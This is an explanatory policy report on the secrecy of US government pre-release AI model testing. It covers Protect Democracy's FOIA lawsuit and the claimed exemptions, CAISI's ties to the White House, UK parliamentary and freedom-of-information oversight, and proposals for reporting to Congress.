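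### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A requester can sue if the agency refuses or takes too long. The best-documented attempt to use FOIA to get records of the government's AI testing is by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works to counter threats to American democracy.

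On 7 August 2026 the group asked four agencies for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the participants' names and the legal authority for the scheme. It sent the requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which government and industry share newly found software flaws.

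Protect Democracy asked four agencies for rules, not test results. Its *Complaint* (2026) states that the group doesn't want classified information, and that the benchmark and its thresholds "are not the subject of these requests". The group didn't send a request to the NSA, which has stronger legal protection than any of those four agencies.

Protect Democracy wanted a quick answer, arguing that each new model went through the secret process before anyone could judge the rules. On 17 August the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. This explanation was plausible, since the office had a backlog of 144 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year, during which it processed 110 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). FOIA responses are slow across the government, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's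 Frontier* reports that the total backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year.

The group sued on 1 September. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, it narrowed its request to four categories of records: the framework, the terms for GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and records on the legal authority for both programmes. The Information wrote that the government's later refusal came despite an agreement struck that month, but an agency can agree to search for a narrower set of records and still claim all are exempt.

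In a letter dated 30 October, the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, wrote that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would withhold all of them in full. The office attached a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and lists the exemptions claimed for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises both documents.

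| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (protected by another law), 5 (internal advice and legal privilege) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (commercial confidences) |

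The records are secret, but the index shows that the first message to a developer about trusted partners for a "covered model" is dated 25 June. That was a day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before the framework. The administration was therefore choosing who could use at least one unreleased model before it had finished writing the rules. "Covered" may be the label that government lawyers used in October, so the date doesn't prove that NSA's director had made a formal designation by June.

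The government pointed only to the draft order for legal authority. That draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. The index lists no finished legal opinion on the scheme, though it probably should have if these agencies had one. It also lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

### How strong the exemptions are

Exemption 1 applies only to records that an official has properly classified. On 3 August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, yet the October letter claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been mistaken, or some of the seven pages may have been classified all along. The government could also have classified the framework after the request arrived. Obama's order on classified information allows this if a senior official directs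 it and considers each document separately. "Grave damage" doesn't match any of the order's three standards, which are damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage.

The messages to developers raise a similar problem, because the government would have to explain how companies could receive secret information. All the recipients may have had clearances, but the index as summarised doesn't show that they did.

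For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The Act could cover a company's warning about a flaw, but it seems an odd basis for withholding rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 is meant to protect candid internal advice such as the draft order. It's a weaker reason to withhold the finished framework, because courts generally don't let agencies hide rules they apply. The government also claimed the privilege for communications with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the framework, argued in August that the cyber director's office and the other agencies have no executive privilege, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*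 (2026).

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from outside. The government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists. This is probably its best argument for withholding the messages, since companies do keep customer lists private. Protect Democracy could answer that the public wants to know whom the government approved, and that the approvals were the government's own decisions.

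A judge can read all 60 pages in private before deciding, but courts defer heavily to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

Even a complete victory wouldn't reveal how any model did in a test. NSA could withhold its scores under FOIA's Exemption 1 and under a 1959 law that protects information about its activities, classified or not. The Atomic Energy Act would protect Restricted Data in NNSA's records. FOIA generally doesn't cover records that only a private company holds, as National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains. If NSA tested a model on the developer's computers and kept only a summary, the public could request only the summary.

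Lawsuits against the testing decisions themselves would be even harder. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the order relies on executive discretion and so avoids ordinary rulemaking and, as far as possible, the courts. A developer that voluntarily delays a model has no penalty to challenge, and a customer who loses access as a result would struggle to show which government decision caused the harm.

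### CAISI's independence from the White House

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request led some critics to fear that the White House would soften the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

The centre had little independence left to lose after its director was removed in April and its public reports stopped in June. Transformer noted in July that nobody in the federal government or at the developers had a legal duty to listen to the centre, and that it had played only a minor part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. On that evidence, closer contact with the White House might give its test results more influence.

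But the new arrangement could make the centre harder to scrutinize. The Commerce Department is subject to FOIA and its officials regularly testify to Congress, whereas the president's closest advisers are mostly outside FOIA and often refuse to testify. The Associated Press didn't name the office involved. If it was the cyber director's office, the public could still request its records, though the Protect Democracy case shows that such requests may produce little. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* explains that the office's staff don't process requests for the White House Office, a separate body that includes many of the president's personal advisers.

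Informality also makes scrutiny harder. An inspector general could use a written order to check who was allowed to change a finding, but if an adviser suggests different wording in a phone call, there may be no record of it.

### Oversight in Britain

The Intelligence and Security Committee is Britain's closest equivalent to the US congressional intelligence committees. Parliament appoints its members from people the prime minister nominates. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the heads of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 must give the committee what it asks for unless a secretary of state vetoes the request. The committee usually can't examine an operation that is still under way, and the prime minister can remove passages from its reports if they would harm the agencies' work.

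The committee could therefore ask GCHQ what NCSC contributes to UK AISI's tests. Its authority over the institute is less certain. The Act covers the three agencies, and a memorandum with the prime minister lists other government work that the committee may examine. The 2013 memorandum included defence intelligence and parts of the Home Office and Cabinet Office, but not Dstl's scientific research. UK AISI didn't exist until ten years later.

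In the House of Commons, the science committee covers UK AISI's department and the defence committee covers Dstl, but neither has a general right to see classified information. Select committees can call for witnesses and papers, though in practice ministers decide which officials attend and what they may say. The committees have still obtained some useful information, such as Henry de Zoete's letter about UK AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1.

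Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers UK AISI, as part of a government department, and Dstl. It doesn't cover GCHQ. Anyone who is refused information can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, which can examine withheld material in closed session. The main exemptions are close to the American ones:

- Section 23 covers information that GCHQ or another security body supplied, or that relates to one. This exemption is absolute, so the tribunal can't order release in the public interest.
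- Section 24 covers other information if withholding it is necessary for national security. Officials must weigh the public interest. A minister can certify that the exemption applies, and the tribunal can review the certificate.
- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information that could harm someone's commercial interests. It also requires officials to weigh the public interest.

Close cooperation with GCHQ can therefore reduce what a civilian institute has to disclose. Suppose UK AISI designs two cyber tests, one alone and one with advice from NCSC. A requester could argue that the public interest in the first test outweighs the developer's wish for privacy. The requester couldn't use that argument to get NCSC's advice on the second test, because the advice would fall under Section 23.

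### Whether cleared overseers are enough

Critics of the American cyber scheme say that nobody outside the executive branch has to be told anything. Protect Democracy claimed in September that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules.

One argument against direct public oversight of secrets is that elected members and cleared inspectors can read the full record, including the test questions, while a redacted report would give the public very little to judge. Congress also hears about at least some secret AI work. Warner, for example, knew about the Mythos exercise on classified systems.

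This is a good answer for the benchmark's tasks and scores, but it doesn't justify withholding the framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". A committee can't easily tell whether NSA broke the rules if the administration hasn't shown it the rules.

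Secret oversight also works badly when overseers don't know what to ask for. An inspector general may not know that a test took place, or may lack staff who can tell a good cyber benchmark from a poor one. A committee that finds a serious problem may be unable to tell the public or the developer. The lack of an announced inquiry is only weak evidence that nobody has looked. However, a committee could confirm that it had received the framework and the list of tested models without revealing either.

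De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable and proposes a compromise in which the government would publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also send Congress an unclassified summary. Agencies that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would return the scheme to Congress for a decision. She compares this with export controls, which have long used public limits, such as encryption key strength, while officials kept their assessment methods secret.

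Several bills before Congress in 2026 would have required more reporting, though mostly from developers:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy.
- Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe.
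- The FRONTIER Act covers risk transparency and outside audits as well as incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

These accounts don't mention any requirement that NSA or NNSA report classified test results to Congress. The bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Congress could instead add a short reporting requirement to one of the yearly bills that authorise defence and intelligence spending. Those bills often have classified sections, so the agencies could send the scores to the committees in secret and publish only the number of models they tested.
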